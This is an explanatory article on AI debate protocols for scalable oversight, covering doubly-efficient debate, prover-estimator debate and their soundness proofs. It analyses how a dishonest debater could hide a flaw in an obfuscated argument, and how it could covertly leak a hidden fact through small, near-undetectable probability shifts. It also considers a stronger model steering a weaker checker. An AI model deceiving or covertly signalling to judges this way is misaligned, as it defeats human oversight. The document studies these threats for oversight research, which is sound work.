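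Google DeepMind's code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, proves the protocol's correctness in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and bounds how many oracle questions each party asks. It counts only these questions as time, so the full running times and the memory use still rest on the theorem's written proof. Its constants differ from those in the paper.

The tolerance leaves Alice some freedom, and the theorem doesn't restrict how she uses it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, suppose she wants to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact that is not under debate. For example, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, she may want to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. She moves all her probabilities slightly up if the fact is true and slightly down if it is false. As long as the shift stays below 1/(16d), an honest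 Bob almost never has grounds to object, and the verdict's probability changes by little more than one percentage point. When the answers are uncertain, the transcript's information about the hidden fact grows with the number of rounds until it reveals the fact.

Holland and colleagues suggest also letting Bob object to a steady drift over many rounds. This catches much smaller shifts but requires the judge to sample more, and they prove that it works only against this way of leaking. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a correct verdict but not an impartial transcript.

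### When Alice has to find the solution herself

So far M has been a fixed set of instructions. A researcher might instead ask whether caffeine improves learning and leave the model to devise the plan, justify it and carry it out. Alice then first writes a proposed solution, called a witness, and the debate is about the program that checks it. If no valid witness exists, the check fails whatever she writes, and Bob wins as before.

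The theorems below omit constant factors. S is the amount of memory that M uses, and m is the length of one question to the oracle.

| Human answers | Cross-examination | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human queries | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | T log T | S log T | Constant (at most 1) | Always |
| Fixed | Yes | T log T | m log T | Constant (at most 1) | Always |
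| Random, M is K-Lipschitz | Yes | K² T log T | K² + m log T | K² | With probability at least 3/5 |

With a witness, the bounds in the last two rows stay the same, and T is the time needed to check the witness. (For fixed answers, the paper states the debater's time as T, but its proof gives T log T.) The time limit applies once Alice has the witness. Finding a good plan may take far longer, and the theorem does not bound that search.

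### Why a flaw cannot hide

Alice's obfuscated argument about the number N relied on claims that neither debater could evaluate, such as "this interval contains no factor". In doubly-efficient debate, each step must be either a mechanical operation or a question that a person can answer directly, so Alice would have to replace such claims with the individual divisions. For a number the size of RSA-2048, that means writing out more than 10^300 divisions. If M is an ordinary primality test instead, the transcript is short, and Bob can find any false line by running the same test.

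So the protocol only allows arguments in which Bob can easily search for the flaw, because the search takes him about as long as it took to write the argument down. It doesn't help him find the flaw in an argument that is hard to search.

This relies on both debaters predicting human answers well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming too much of the models, and ask whether approximately correct predictions would be enough. If Bob could not predict the human answers to some questions, Alice could hide a mistake among them, and he would again have to guess.

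### What the full transcript costs

Suppose Alice breaks a claim into q = 3 subclaims, breaks each of those into three more, and so on for d = 10 levels. A claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are true. The bottom level has 3^10 = 59,049 questions simple enough for a person to answer, and there are 29,524 claims above them.

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes down all 88,573 values. Bob works out the whole tree and points to one value. If that value belongs to a claim above the bottom level, the judge looks at the claim's three subclaims and counts. If it is at the bottom, the judge asks one person one question. A recursive debate also ends with one question to one person, but it follows a single path, so Alice states only three subclaims at each of ten levels, or 30 in all.

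| Width q | Depth d | Questions at the bottom, q^d | Subclaims on a single path, q · d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 59,049 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | about 3.5 billion | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 100 |

The protocol cuts human work from the 59,049 questions a person would have to answer alone to one, but it does not reduce the debaters' work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the same trade-off for any tree of width q and depth d, with one query to the oracle but time of order q^d, which it calls "infeasible in most cases".

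In complexity theory, this can still count as efficient. If the depth d grows like log₂ n, where n is the problem size, then 3^d is about n^1.585, which is polynomial. When n is a million, that is a few billion values to write out.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* addresses the objection that some AI computations might have no human-checkable version. Human judgment is also a computation, so if any computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown, as is usually assumed, a human-checkable version exists and is at most polynomially longer. That version can still be much longer, though. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while a justification that a person could follow might be about as long as the training data.

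Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their prover-estimator paper that a coding model writing out its whole argument would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, the model would explain only the function that the other side had questioned.

The extra work continues after training. Under the 2023 proposal, the two models still debate whenever somebody uses the system. No person takes part, and the user trusts Alice's answer as long as Bob finds no flaw. Every answer therefore needs a full transcript, which a second model has to check.

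Brown-Cohen and colleagues end by asking whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy without a complete human-checkable transcript. Prover-estimator debate and the October 2026 protocol are attempts to provide such a strategy.

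## Prover-estimator debate: the rules, the rewards and the theorem

Prover-estimator debate goes back to following a single path through an argument, but Alice chooses the path, and Bob only estimates how likely her subclaims are to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare his task to code review. Reviewers find it hard to pinpoint a bug by reading code, but they can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

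The rules below come from the July 2026 version of their paper. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described an earlier version with a different scoring system, so formulas from the two versions can't be combined.

### The rules

A debate starts from a yes-or-no question x, such as whether a number is prime. Each claim breaks into q subclaims, and this repeats for d levels, until a person can judge the claims that remain. Everyone agrees in advance on a combining rule, which takes the answers to a claim's subclaims and returns the answer to the claim. The simplest rule makes a claim true if all its subclaims are true.

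The rules also need a number ρ, the stability of the argument. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. The size of the rewards depends on r = 1/ρ.

Alice first answers the question with 1 for yes or 0 for no. Bob then states p_d, his probability that the true answer is yes. A trusted source of randomness draws a bit that is 1 with probability p_d, and Alice earns a small opening reward of r^(d+1) if the bit matches her answer.

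The rounds then run from k = d down to k = 1. Each round concerns one claim, to which Bob has already assigned a probability p_k.

1. Alice places a bet b_k on Bob's probability. She says +1 if it is too low, −1 if it is too high and 0 if it is about right.
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over their answers, which means one probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false.
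4. The trusted source draws one combination from Bob's distribution. The combining rule turns it into an answer m_k for the claim, either 1 or 0, and Alice receives her reward for the round.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. Bob's probability for it, p_(k−1), follows from the joint distribution he has just given.

In round 0, Alice bets once more and a person judges the last claim. The rewards are:

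Opening: r^(d+1) if the random bit matches Alice's answer, and 0 otherwise

Round k, from d down to 1: r^k · b_k · (m_k − p_k)

Round 0: b_0 · (the person's answer − p_0)

Alice's payoff is the sum of these, and Bob's is the same number with the opposite sign. (The total printed with the protocol leaves out the opening reward, but both halves of the proof count it.)

Until round 0, Alice bets that Bob will contradict himself, and nobody compares his probabilities with the truth. Suppose Bob gives a claim probability 0.9, but his distribution over its subclaims implies only 0.6. If Alice bet that 0.9 was too high, she earns 0.3 · r^k on average. If the two probabilities agree, her expected reward for the round is zero whatever she bets, because the source draws the combination from Bob's own distribution.

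The person in round 0 may need a detail that only Alice can supply, such as one line of a proof. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate provides it, so her answer can't depend on the path the debate took.

Bob's last probability has to match what the person says, even if the person is mistaken. In a comment on the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people were biased, for example against claims with a negative tone. Alice could steer towards such claims, forcing Bob to contradict either the person or his own earlier probabilities. Irving replied that systematic bias can spoil even the full computation, in which people judge every branch, whether or not debate is a safe shortcut for it.

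### Bob's answer to the factoring argument

In Alice's obfuscated argument, N is the product of two secret primes, but she claims that it is prime. The smaller factor is below √N, so she only needs to claim that no number from 2 to √N divides N. For a number the size of RSA-2048, repeatedly splitting this range into four intervals reaches single numbers after about 512 levels.

Three levels are enough to show how Bob replies. Suppose there are 64 candidates, exactly one of which divides N, and neither debater can do better than guess which. An interval is free of factors if all four of its parts are, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a stability of 4 for a rule like this when all four subclaims are true. So q = 4, d = 3, ρ = 4 and r = 1/4.

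The example assumes that neither debater can factor N, but the theorem does not depend on this assumption. The assumption is worth stating because, in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether factoring is involved.

Alice answers that N is prime. Bob has run a primality test and knows it isn't, so he gives her answer probability 0 and she gets no opening reward. She then splits the candidate factors into four intervals and claims that each interval is free of factors. Bob knows exactly one of these claims is false but not which one, so he gives probability 1/4 to each of the four cases in which one claim is false and the other three are true. He therefore gives probability 0 to all four claims being true, which matches the probability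 he gave her answer.

Taken alone, each interval now has probability 3/4 of being free of factors. Alice picks one and splits it into four. To stay consistent, Bob puts 3/4 on all four parts being free of factors and divides the remaining 1/4 evenly among the four combinations with one false claim. He does the same at the next level:

| Round | Reward multiplier | Bob's probability for the current claim | His probability that all four subclaims are true | His probability for each combination with one false subclaim | Probability of each subclaim taken alone |
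|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 15/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 1/64 | 63/64 |
| 0 | 1 | 63/64 | A person tests the candidate | | |

In rounds 3, 2 and 1 Bob is consistent, so Alice's expected reward is zero. In round 0, the claim is that a particular candidate does not divide N, and Bob assigns this probability 63/64. If Alice bets that the probability is too low, she gains 1/64 in 63 cases out of 64 and loses 63/64 in the remaining case, so her average reward is zero. If she bets that it is too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero.

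Bob knew that there was a mistake but did not know where. His probabilities described exactly that, so he never had to find the factor.

Now suppose that Alice can do a little better than guessing, and reaches the true factor with probability π. If she bets that Bob's last probability is too high, her expected reward is

π · 63/64 − (1 − π) · 1/64 = π − 1/64,

which is exactly her edge over a random guess. If she knows the factor, she earns 63/64, and she earns it by exposing the flaw in her own argument. An honest prover with a suitable argument of the same depth can count on only r^4 = 1/256. A lying Alice therefore does better than an honest one as soon as she can hit the factor about 1.95 per cent of the time, when blind guessing hits it 1.56 per cent of the time.

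Bob can also lose by overlooking something easy. N is odd, so an even candidate cannot divide it. If Bob spreads his doubt evenly over all 64 candidates and some are even, Alice steers the debate to an even one, bets that 63/64 is too low and gains 1/64 every time. Spreading the doubt evenly works only when the candidates look alike to Alice. Otherwise, Bob has to account for anything she can work out about them.

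### Why separate probabilities would fail

It might seem enough for Bob to give each of the first four intervals its own probability of 3/4. This is the right number for each interval, but if the trusted source drew the four answers independently, all four claims would come out true with probability

(3/4)^4 = 81/256, or about 0.32.

Bob had just said that the chance of this was 0. Alice would bet that 0 was too low and collect an average of 1/64 × 81/256, or about 0.0049, in the first round alone. That is more than the 0.0039 (1/256) that an honest prover can count on, so she would have a reason to lie.

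Choosing different independent probabilities would not help Bob. The four multiply to 0 only if one of them is 0, so he would have to say which interval contains the factor. He would usually be wrong, and Alice could pick the interval he named and bet against him.

The joint distribution lets the estimator say that exactly one claim is false without saying which. Barnes and Christiano met the same difficulty in their 2020 experiments. An honest debater might know that two claims could not both be true but not know which was false, and giving each a probability of 50 per cent doesn't show that they conflict. They solved this by making each answer conditional on the earlier ones, so that the second claim gets probability 0 if the first is true.

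The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate also used conditional probabilities. For the four intervals, Bob could give a probability of 3/4 that the first is free of factors, 2/3 that the second is if the first is, 1/2 that the third is if the first two are, and 0 that the fourth is if the first three are. These multiply to 0, as they should. In the 2026 version, Bob gives the whole distribution at once. This takes 16 numbers for four subclaims and would take about a million for 20, which is one reason the theorem is practical only when q is small.

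### Why the rewards grow

Bob might also try spreading doubt thinly against an honest argument, since it works so well against a dishonest one. Suppose that N is prime and Alice says so, but Bob says 0 anyway and then plays as in the table, as if one of the 64 candidates were a factor. His numbers are consistent from round to round, so Alice gains nothing on average before round 0. In round 0, whichever candidate Alice has picked, the person finds that it does not divide N, and Alice gains 1/64 because she bet that 63/64 was too low.

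If Bob had admitted at the start that N was prime, he would have lost only the opening reward of 1/256, which is a quarter of what he loses by lying.

He can't reduce this cost by choosing a better moment to return to the truth:

| Round in which Bob switches to the truth | His error at that point | Reward multiplier | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
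| 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| 0 (the person's judgment) | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |

At each level, Bob can spread his error over four subclaims and make it four times smaller. The reward multiplier grows by the same factor, so the delay gains him nothing. If every reward, including the opening one, had a multiplier of 1, he would avoid a loss of 1 by lying at the start and lose only 1/64 at the end. In general, stability means Bob can divide his error by at most ρ per level, which is why the rewards grow by a factor of ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this growth is enough against every strategy, including those in which Bob accepts losses in some rounds to gain in others.

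Bob makes the same statements whether N is prime or composite. If Alice also places the same bets, the two debates look alike until the person tests the last candidate, and even then they differ only one time in 64. Alice gains 1/64 on average when N is prime, but the rare large loss cancels her gains when N is composite. A judge who sees one debate therefore learns very little about N, but the average gain over many debates separates honest provers from dishonest ones.

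Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which is 64 here. The old recursive debate would need just as many if Bob chose subclaims at random, since he would hit the factor once in 64 debates. Prover-estimator debate needs fewer debates only when ρ is well below q, so that no small group of subclaims can decide the conclusion.

### The theorem

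The main theorem turns this comparison of averages into a general guarantee. It covers questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a program can check in a polynomial number of steps, consulting a human along the way. Checking such a proof can always be decomposed in at least one natural way, by the repeated halving used in the 2018 debate.

Let 𝒜 be any set of strategies for Alice, such as all the models with a given architecture and size. Questions of length n come from a fixed distribution. The theorem has two parts:

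- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on all but a share γ of the questions, one strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers both the question and every subclaim in the decomposition. Suppose also that the decomposition is ρ-stable on all but a share γ. Then 𝒜 contains a strategy for Alice with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every Bob, on all but a share 2γ of the questions.
- **Soundness.** For every Alice in 𝒜 and every η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most Pr[her answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. This Bob is a circuit with queries to Alice, and its size is at most a constant times q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η².

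The two guarantees differ in almost every respect:

| | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Whose success it guarantees | An honest Alice | An honest Bob |
| Opponent | Any Bob, with unlimited computation | Any Alice in 𝒜 |
| Computation needed to succeed | A strategy in 𝒜 | A circuit that can call this particular Alice |
| Covers | Each question separately, outside the exceptional share | The average over the questions |
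| Needs a stable argument with subclaims that Alice can answer | Yes | No |

Completeness is information-theoretic. Extra computing power doesn't help Bob, because an honest Alice knows the true answers and the human check at the bottom will agree with her. Soundness is relative to what Alice can compute. The theorem sets no upper limit on the strategies in 𝒜, because Bob gets whatever extra ability he needs by querying her. Alice's strategy is fixed first, and the theorem then guarantees a strategy for Bob to match it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this "a technically much weaker condition" than a single strategy for Bob that works against every Alice.

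The soundness bound also lets somebody who trains the models work out from Alice's payoff how often she is right. Take ρ = 4 and d = 3 again, and let η = 0.0001. If Alice averages 0.0038 against a Bob who plays as well as the one in the theorem, the probability that her answer is correct is at least

256 × (0.0038 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.947.

An Alice who is always wrong can average at most 0.0001. The slack η must therefore be much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), which is tiny for a deep debate. A smaller η requires a larger circuit for Bob.

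A low payoff is harder to interpret, because Alice may be lying or may know the right answer but have no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say they need stability for usefulness, not safety. Without it, a truthful Alice may go unrewarded, but a false answer still isn't rewarded on average.

Beth Barnes, whose experiments with Christiano brought the obfuscation problem to light, thought the formal work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. In her comments on the 2025 post, she said she had always seen it as a problem of completeness, because anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the difficulty is doing so without also rejecting good arguments. That seems right about soundness alone, but the theorem also shows that a single reward scheme can give obfuscated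 arguments no advantage while still rewarding honest ones that are stable. It doesn't establish how many true answers have such arguments.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. In the factoring example, she would collect 63/64. The theorem lets Bob call Alice's strategy, so he can see which interval she would choose and how she would bet, and lower his probability there in advance. Irving suggested that in practice Bob could be the same model as Alice or a similar one, and could have access to her reasoning or context. He said that some guarantee that "B knows what A knows" is necessary. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways that Bob cannot defend against.

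## How the estimator's probabilities are made indistinguishable from the truth

Soundness means that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from earning much by lying. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues first show that, for any limited class of tests, a fairly small circuit can produce probabilities that no test in the class can distinguish from the truth. They then show that Alice's rewards are themselves tests of this kind.

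### The definition

Let x stand for everything in front of Bob when he has to answer: the original question, the current claim, its q subclaims and the probability he gave the claim earlier. Let z be one combination of true and false for the subclaims, and let Z be the set of all such combinations, so that its size |Z| is 2^q. Two functions turn x into a probability distribution over Z:

- g(x) is the truth, which puts probability 1 on the correct combination.
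- h(x) is Bob's distribution.

A test f reads x, one combination z and Bob's distribution h(x), and returns a number between −1 and 1. Let μ be the distribution that x comes from, and F a finite family of tests. Then h is (δ, F)-indistinguishable from g if every f in F satisfies

| E[f(x, z, h(x)), z drawn from g(x)] − E[f(x, z, h(x)), z drawn from h(x)] | < δ,

where x is drawn from μ in both averages.

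The test receives Bob's probabilities for a randomly chosen situation, together with either the correct answers or a random draw from Bob's distribution. Its average output must be almost the same in both cases. The quantity on the left is the test's advantage, as for any distinguisher, except that the outputs can now be any numbers from −1 to 1.

Because the test takes h(x) as input, it can pick out the cases where Bob says 0.9 and check whether the answer is "yes" in about nine out of ten of them. But the condition applies to an average over x, so h(x) may be far from g(x) for every x.

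### Probabilities for things that are already settled

The definition is nearly the same as the one in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a standard for predictions about events that happen only once. A cancer patient either survives for five years or doesn't, so it is unclear what would make a predicted 70 per cent chance of survival correct. Dwork, Kim and colleagues use the predicted probability to draw an imaginary outcome for each patient. The predictions are good enough if no test in a given class can tell records with the imaginary outcomes from records with the real ones.

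Suppose that half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient observer can tell which group a patient belongs to. Predicting a 1/2 chance of survival for every patient then passes every efficient test, even though each prediction is off by 1/2. Bob's probability of 3/4 for each interval in the factoring argument is the same kind of estimate.

The definition gives the test Bob's probabilities in both cases and changes only the answers. A stricter definition would require Bob's probabilities themselves to look like the true ones. The true ones here are all 0 or 1, so a test could distinguish them from Bob's by finding a number in between. Dwork and colleagues show that this stricter requirement forces the predictions to be statistically close to the true probabilities, which defeats the purpose.

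They also distinguish four levels of access that a test might have to the predictor. The more access the tests have, the larger the predictor that their constructions need. Here s is the size of the tests, ε is the largest advantage allowed and n is the length of a question in bits:

| Access | What the test may see of the predictor | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Order s/ε² |
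| Sample | Its prediction for the question at hand | Order s/ε² |
| Oracle | Also its predictions for up to c other questions | s times c to a power of order 1/ε² |
| Code | The whole program (tests of polynomial size) | n to a power that is itself exponential in 1/ε² |

Prover-estimator debate needs only sample access, because Alice sees Bob's probabilities for the claims in front of her and cannot find out what he would have said about others. If the rules gave her oracle access, so that she could find out, Bob might need a vastly larger circuit. Dwork and colleagues show that oracle access sometimes requires running time exponential in 1/ε, assuming a standard conjecture about counting fully connected groups in networks.

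The core theorem dates from 2009, when Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* that every function with values between 0 and 1, however hard to compute, has an efficient "simulator". The simulator combines on the order of 1/ε² tests, and every test in the class has a correlation with the simulator that is within ε of its correlation with the original function. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) states that in the usual case, where the tests are circuits of polynomial size and ε shrinks only polynomially, the simulator has polynomial size too. The tests in this theorem read the input but not the simulator's output, so the theorem corresponds to the first row of the table.

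Trevisan and colleagues point out that the simulator may make many mistakes. Roughly, the theorem guarantees that the tests cannot distinguish inputs where the simulator's output is too high from those where it is too low. This is the guarantee Bob needs, because Alice is paid for betting on the direction of his error.

### Correcting a guess, one test at a time

To build h, start from total ignorance and repair it:

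1. Give every combination the same probability, 1/|Z|, whatever x is.
2. Look for a test in F whose advantage against the current guess is at least δ. If there is none, stop.
3. If the test's average is higher on the true answers than on the guessed ones, add η · f(x, z, h(x)) to the probability of every combination z, for every x at once. If its average is lower, subtract the same amount. The number η is a small step size.
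4. The results may be negative or fail to add up to 1. For each x, replace them with the nearest genuine probability distribution.
5. Return to step 2.

The smallest interesting case has two yes-or-no questions. Question a comes up three times in four, and its true answer is yes. Question b comes up one time in four, and its true answer is no. The class contains one test, which outputs 1 if the answer it is given is yes and 0 otherwise, whatever the question is. In this example, δ is 0.1 and η is 0.2.

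The test averages 0.75 on the true answers and 0.5 on the first guess, so its advantage is 0.25 and the guess needs correcting. Adding 0.2 to "yes" on both questions gives 0.7 for yes and 0.5 for no. These add up to 1.2, so subtracting 0.1 from each gives the nearest distribution, which is 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no.

| | Probability of yes, on both questions | Advantage of the test |
|---|---|---|
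| Start | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After one correction | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| After two corrections | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The advantage is now below 0.1, so the procedure stops. Bob says 0.7 for both questions. On question b, where the answer is no, his estimate is further from the truth than when he started. The test cannot detect this because it does not take the question as input.

Suppose we now add a test that outputs 1 whenever the answer is correct. It averages 1 on the true answers but only 0.6 on Bob's, an advantage of 0.4, so the corrections resume. The next correction raises Bob's probability for question a to 0.8 and lowers his probability for question b to 0.6. A class that includes this test represents an Alice who can answer both questions, so Bob has to get close to the truth, whereas the first test alone only required him to get the overall frequency about right.

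### Why the corrections come to an end

In the example the procedure stopped after two corrections, but it is not obvious that it always stops, since a correction that satisfies one test could spoil the guess for another. The proof measures the average squared distance between guess and truth:

Φ = E over x of Σ (g(x, z) − h(x, z))²,

where the sum runs over all z. For the uniform guess this equals 1 − 1/|Z|, and it can never fall below 0.

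The advantage of a test can be written in a similar form. Averaging f over draws from g(x) means adding up g(x, z) · f(x, z, h(x)) over all z, and the same goes for h, so the advantage before taking absolute values is

E over x of Σ (g(x, z) − h(x, z)) · f(x, z, h(x)).

A test with a large advantage is therefore one that lines up with Bob's errors, and moving the guess in the test's direction moves it towards the truth on average. Suppose the advantage is positive and at least δ. Expanding the square after the correction gives

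new Φ = Φ − 2η · (advantage) + η² · E[Σ f²] ≤ Φ − 2ηδ + η²|Z|,

because each f² is at most 1 and there are |Z| of them. The choice η = δ/|Z| makes the drop at least δ²/|Z|. If the advantage is negative, subtracting instead of adding gives the same result.

Replacing the numbers with the nearest distribution cannot undo this progress, because the set of probability distributions is convex (it contains every mixture of its members). Moving a point outside a convex set to the nearest point inside never takes it further from any member of the set, and the true distribution is a member.

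So every correction uses up at least δ²/|Z| of a supply that starts at 1 − 1/|Z|. The number of corrections is at most

(1 − 1/|Z|) ÷ (δ²/|Z|) = (|Z| − 1)/δ².

In the example, Φ falls from 0.50 to 0.42 to 0.38, even though the guess for question b gets worse both times. The bound there is 100 corrections with a step size of 0.05. The example used a larger step of 0.2, which happened to work and kept the arithmetic short.

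This calculation adapts the "energy decrease" argument of Trevisan and colleagues. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a bound of the same order by treating the procedure as online gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting a guess as the losses change. With their constants, a known result on how fast the method's average loss shrinks gives at most 9|Z|/δ² corrections.

The tests take Bob's probabilities as input, so a test's output on the same question can change as the procedure corrects those probabilities. Dwork and colleagues raise the worry that this is circular and resolve it by always running the tests on the current probabilities. The truth doesn't change, so each correction still brings Bob's probabilities closer to it, whatever the tests would have returned earlier.

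A circuit computes the final h(x) for a given x by repeating the corrections in order. Each correction evaluates f on all |Z| combinations and performs one projection, so the total is |Z|²/δ² operations, up to a constant, counting each call to a test as one operation. Each correction needs the previous probabilities only for the same x. If tests could also query the probabilities for other questions, each correction would need earlier probabilities for those questions, which would in turn need still earlier probabilities for others. This branching is why the circuits are much larger when tests have oracle access.

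The dependence on 1/δ² is hard to avoid with this method. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) cites a 2018 lower bound showing that a simulator with only black-box access to the tests must call them on the order of 1/ε² times.

The dependence on |Z| is partly a choice. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already extended outcome indistinguishability from yes-or-no outcomes to large sets of outcomes, using a method that adjusts probabilities by multiplying rather than adding. The resources it requires grow with |Z| rather than |Z|², but also with the logarithm of the number of possible strategies for Alice. For neural networks, that logarithm is about as large as the number of weights. With four subclaims, |Z|² is only 256, while a model may have billions of weights, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed an algorithm whose resource requirements don't depend on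 the number of strategies.

### A procedure that nobody can run

Finding a test with a large advantage requires comparing its output on Bob's answers with its output on the true ones. This is feasible in the cancer example because hospitals record who survived. Dwork and colleagues' version can therefore be a learning algorithm that works from samples of real outcomes.

Debate has no such records. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their procedure cannot be run, since the truth "is available only with exponential compute". Anyone with that much compute could find the truth without a debate.

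The finished circuit needs to call the tests, but it doesn't need access to the truth. It contains a list of corrections that specifies which test to apply, in which order, and whether to add or subtract. So the lemma proves that a circuit of bounded size exists but gives no way to find it. Whether training would find a Bob as good as this one is an empirical question.

### Each reward is a test

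The theorem first fixes Alice's strategy. For each round, the class F consists of small circuits that can call this strategy up to q times. The construction then works down from the top of the debate, starting with Bob's opening probability, which the lemma gives when applied to the original questions. This probability and Alice's strategy determine which situations arise in round d, and the lemma gives Bob's distribution for those situations. That determines the situations in round d − 1, and so on down.

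Consider the opening reward, which is r^(d+1) if a bit drawn from Bob's probability matches Alice's answer. Computing it takes one call to Alice and a comparison, so it is a test in the class. If the bit were the true answer, she would earn r^(d+1) exactly when she was right. Replacing the true answer with Bob's bit changes the average by less than δ, so her average opening reward is at most

r^(d+1) · Pr[her answer is correct] + δ.

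In round k, she earns r^k · b_k · (m_k − p_k), where b_k is her bet, p_k is Bob's earlier probability for the claim and m_k is the answer drawn from his new distribution. Let t_k be the true answer to the claim, which nobody in the debate needs to know. Then

m_k − p_k = (m_k − t_k) + (t_k − p_k).

The term m_k − t_k compares Bob's new distribution with the truth. The test for this term applies the combining rule to the answers it receives, then multiplies the result by Alice's bet and r^k. It uses t_k when the answers are true and m_k when they come from Bob's distribution. The test's advantage is below δ, so this term adds less than δ to Alice's average reward.

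The term t_k − p_k concerns the previous round, when Alice chose the current claim from among the subclaims. For this term, the test determines which subclaim she would choose and how she would bet on it, then multiplies her bet by r^k and by the answer to that subclaim. The result is t_k with the true answers and averages p_k with answers from Bob's distribution. This gap is also below δ, so Alice's expected gain in the round is below 2δ, even though she chooses the subclaim after seeing all of Bob's numbers.

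This calculation assumes that true answers to the subclaims always combine into the true answer to the claim, even when a dishonest Alice chooses the subclaims. In the factoring argument, for instance, the combining rule would have to check that her four intervals leave no gap.

In round 0 a person's answer replaces m_k, so only the comparison with Bob's previous probability remains, and it adds less than δ. Over the whole debate,

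Alice's average payoff < r^(d+1) · Pr[her answer is correct] + 2(d + 1)δ.

Setting δ = η/(2d + 2) gives the soundness bound, where η is now the slack in the theorem rather than the step size. (The printed proof has 2d + 1 in place of 2d + 2, apparently because it counts one of the small terms too few. The order of the bound is unaffected.)

In the factoring example, the corrections help Bob by limiting how much Alice gains from choosing the candidate. If she steers the debate to the true factor 5 per cent of the time, her choice serves as a test with an advantage of about 0.034 over a blind guess. Because this exceeds a δ of 0.01, the procedure would keep lowering the estimated probability that the candidates she tends to choose are harmless, until her average advantage was at most δ.

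For the debate with four subclaims and three levels, a slack of 0.0001 requires δ = 1/80,000. With δ this small, the lemma allows up to 96 billion corrections in each round. Far fewer may be enough for a particular Alice, but the proof gives no reason to expect a small number.

### Why the proof needs no hardness assumption

The proof above uses only the geometry of squared distances and the fact that the tests have bounded outputs. Unlike the security of a pseudorandom generator, it does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

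If somebody found a fast way to factor large numbers, encryption based on factoring would no longer be secure. The theorem would still hold, but with a different Bob, because the tests in F call Alice and would gain any ability she gained.

A cryptographic generator has to fool every polynomial-time test, including tests that use much more computation than the generator does. The estimator only has to fool one class of tests, and because that class is fixed before the estimator is built, the estimator may be larger than any test in it. Dwork and colleagues note that a pseudorandom generator uses a simple deterministic process to imitate randomness, whereas an outcome-indistinguishable predictor uses a simple random process to imitate outcomes that may be fully determined.

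Trevisan and colleagues prove that for every size s (at least n) there is a yes-or-no function that no simulator of size s can imitate against tests that are only polynomially larger. The function is slightly too hard for circuits of size s, but a larger test can compute it and so detect the simulator's errors. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, conclude from related lower bounds that this setting has no counterpart to a pseudorandom generator, meaning a small predictor that fools all tests of polynomial size.

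Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, show that every yes-or-no function has a "supersimulator", a circuit that fools tests polynomially larger than itself. This is consistent with the 2009 result because the circuit's size may now depend on the function, up to a limit that is the same for all functions. Supersimulators would be very attractive for oversight because they would let a smaller Bob face a larger Alice, but the limit grows doubly exponentially in 1/ε². In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala give an example where the simulator must fool tests of size s^100 to within an advantage of 1/10, and the limit is n raised to the power 10^300. Debate needs a δ thousands of times smaller than 1/10, so this result is unlikely to help Bob in practice.

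## Why efficient means a small circuit that queries the opponent

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the strategy of Bob, the estimator, as efficient if a small circuit that can query Alice computes it, with each query counted as a single gate. Bob can therefore be efficient even though he may need a larger circuit than any test Alice can run. If Alice is a model that uses 10^15 operations per answer, a Bob with a million gates uses at most about 10^21 operations. Replacing her with a model that needs a thousand times as many operations raises Bob's limit by the same factor and doesn't change the theorem.

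"Efficient" therefore describes Bob's computation relative to Alice's. It limits how many times Bob has to repeat Alice's work, but doesn't guarantee that doing that work even once is feasible.

### Why the limit is relative

Nobody knows what a large neural network can compute. A theorem that assumes debaters have a stated amount of power, such as polynomial time with a particular exponent, would apply to a trained model only if someone could show that the model meets that assumption. The set 𝒜 of Alice's possible strategies can instead be all networks of a given architecture and size, without specifying what they can compute.

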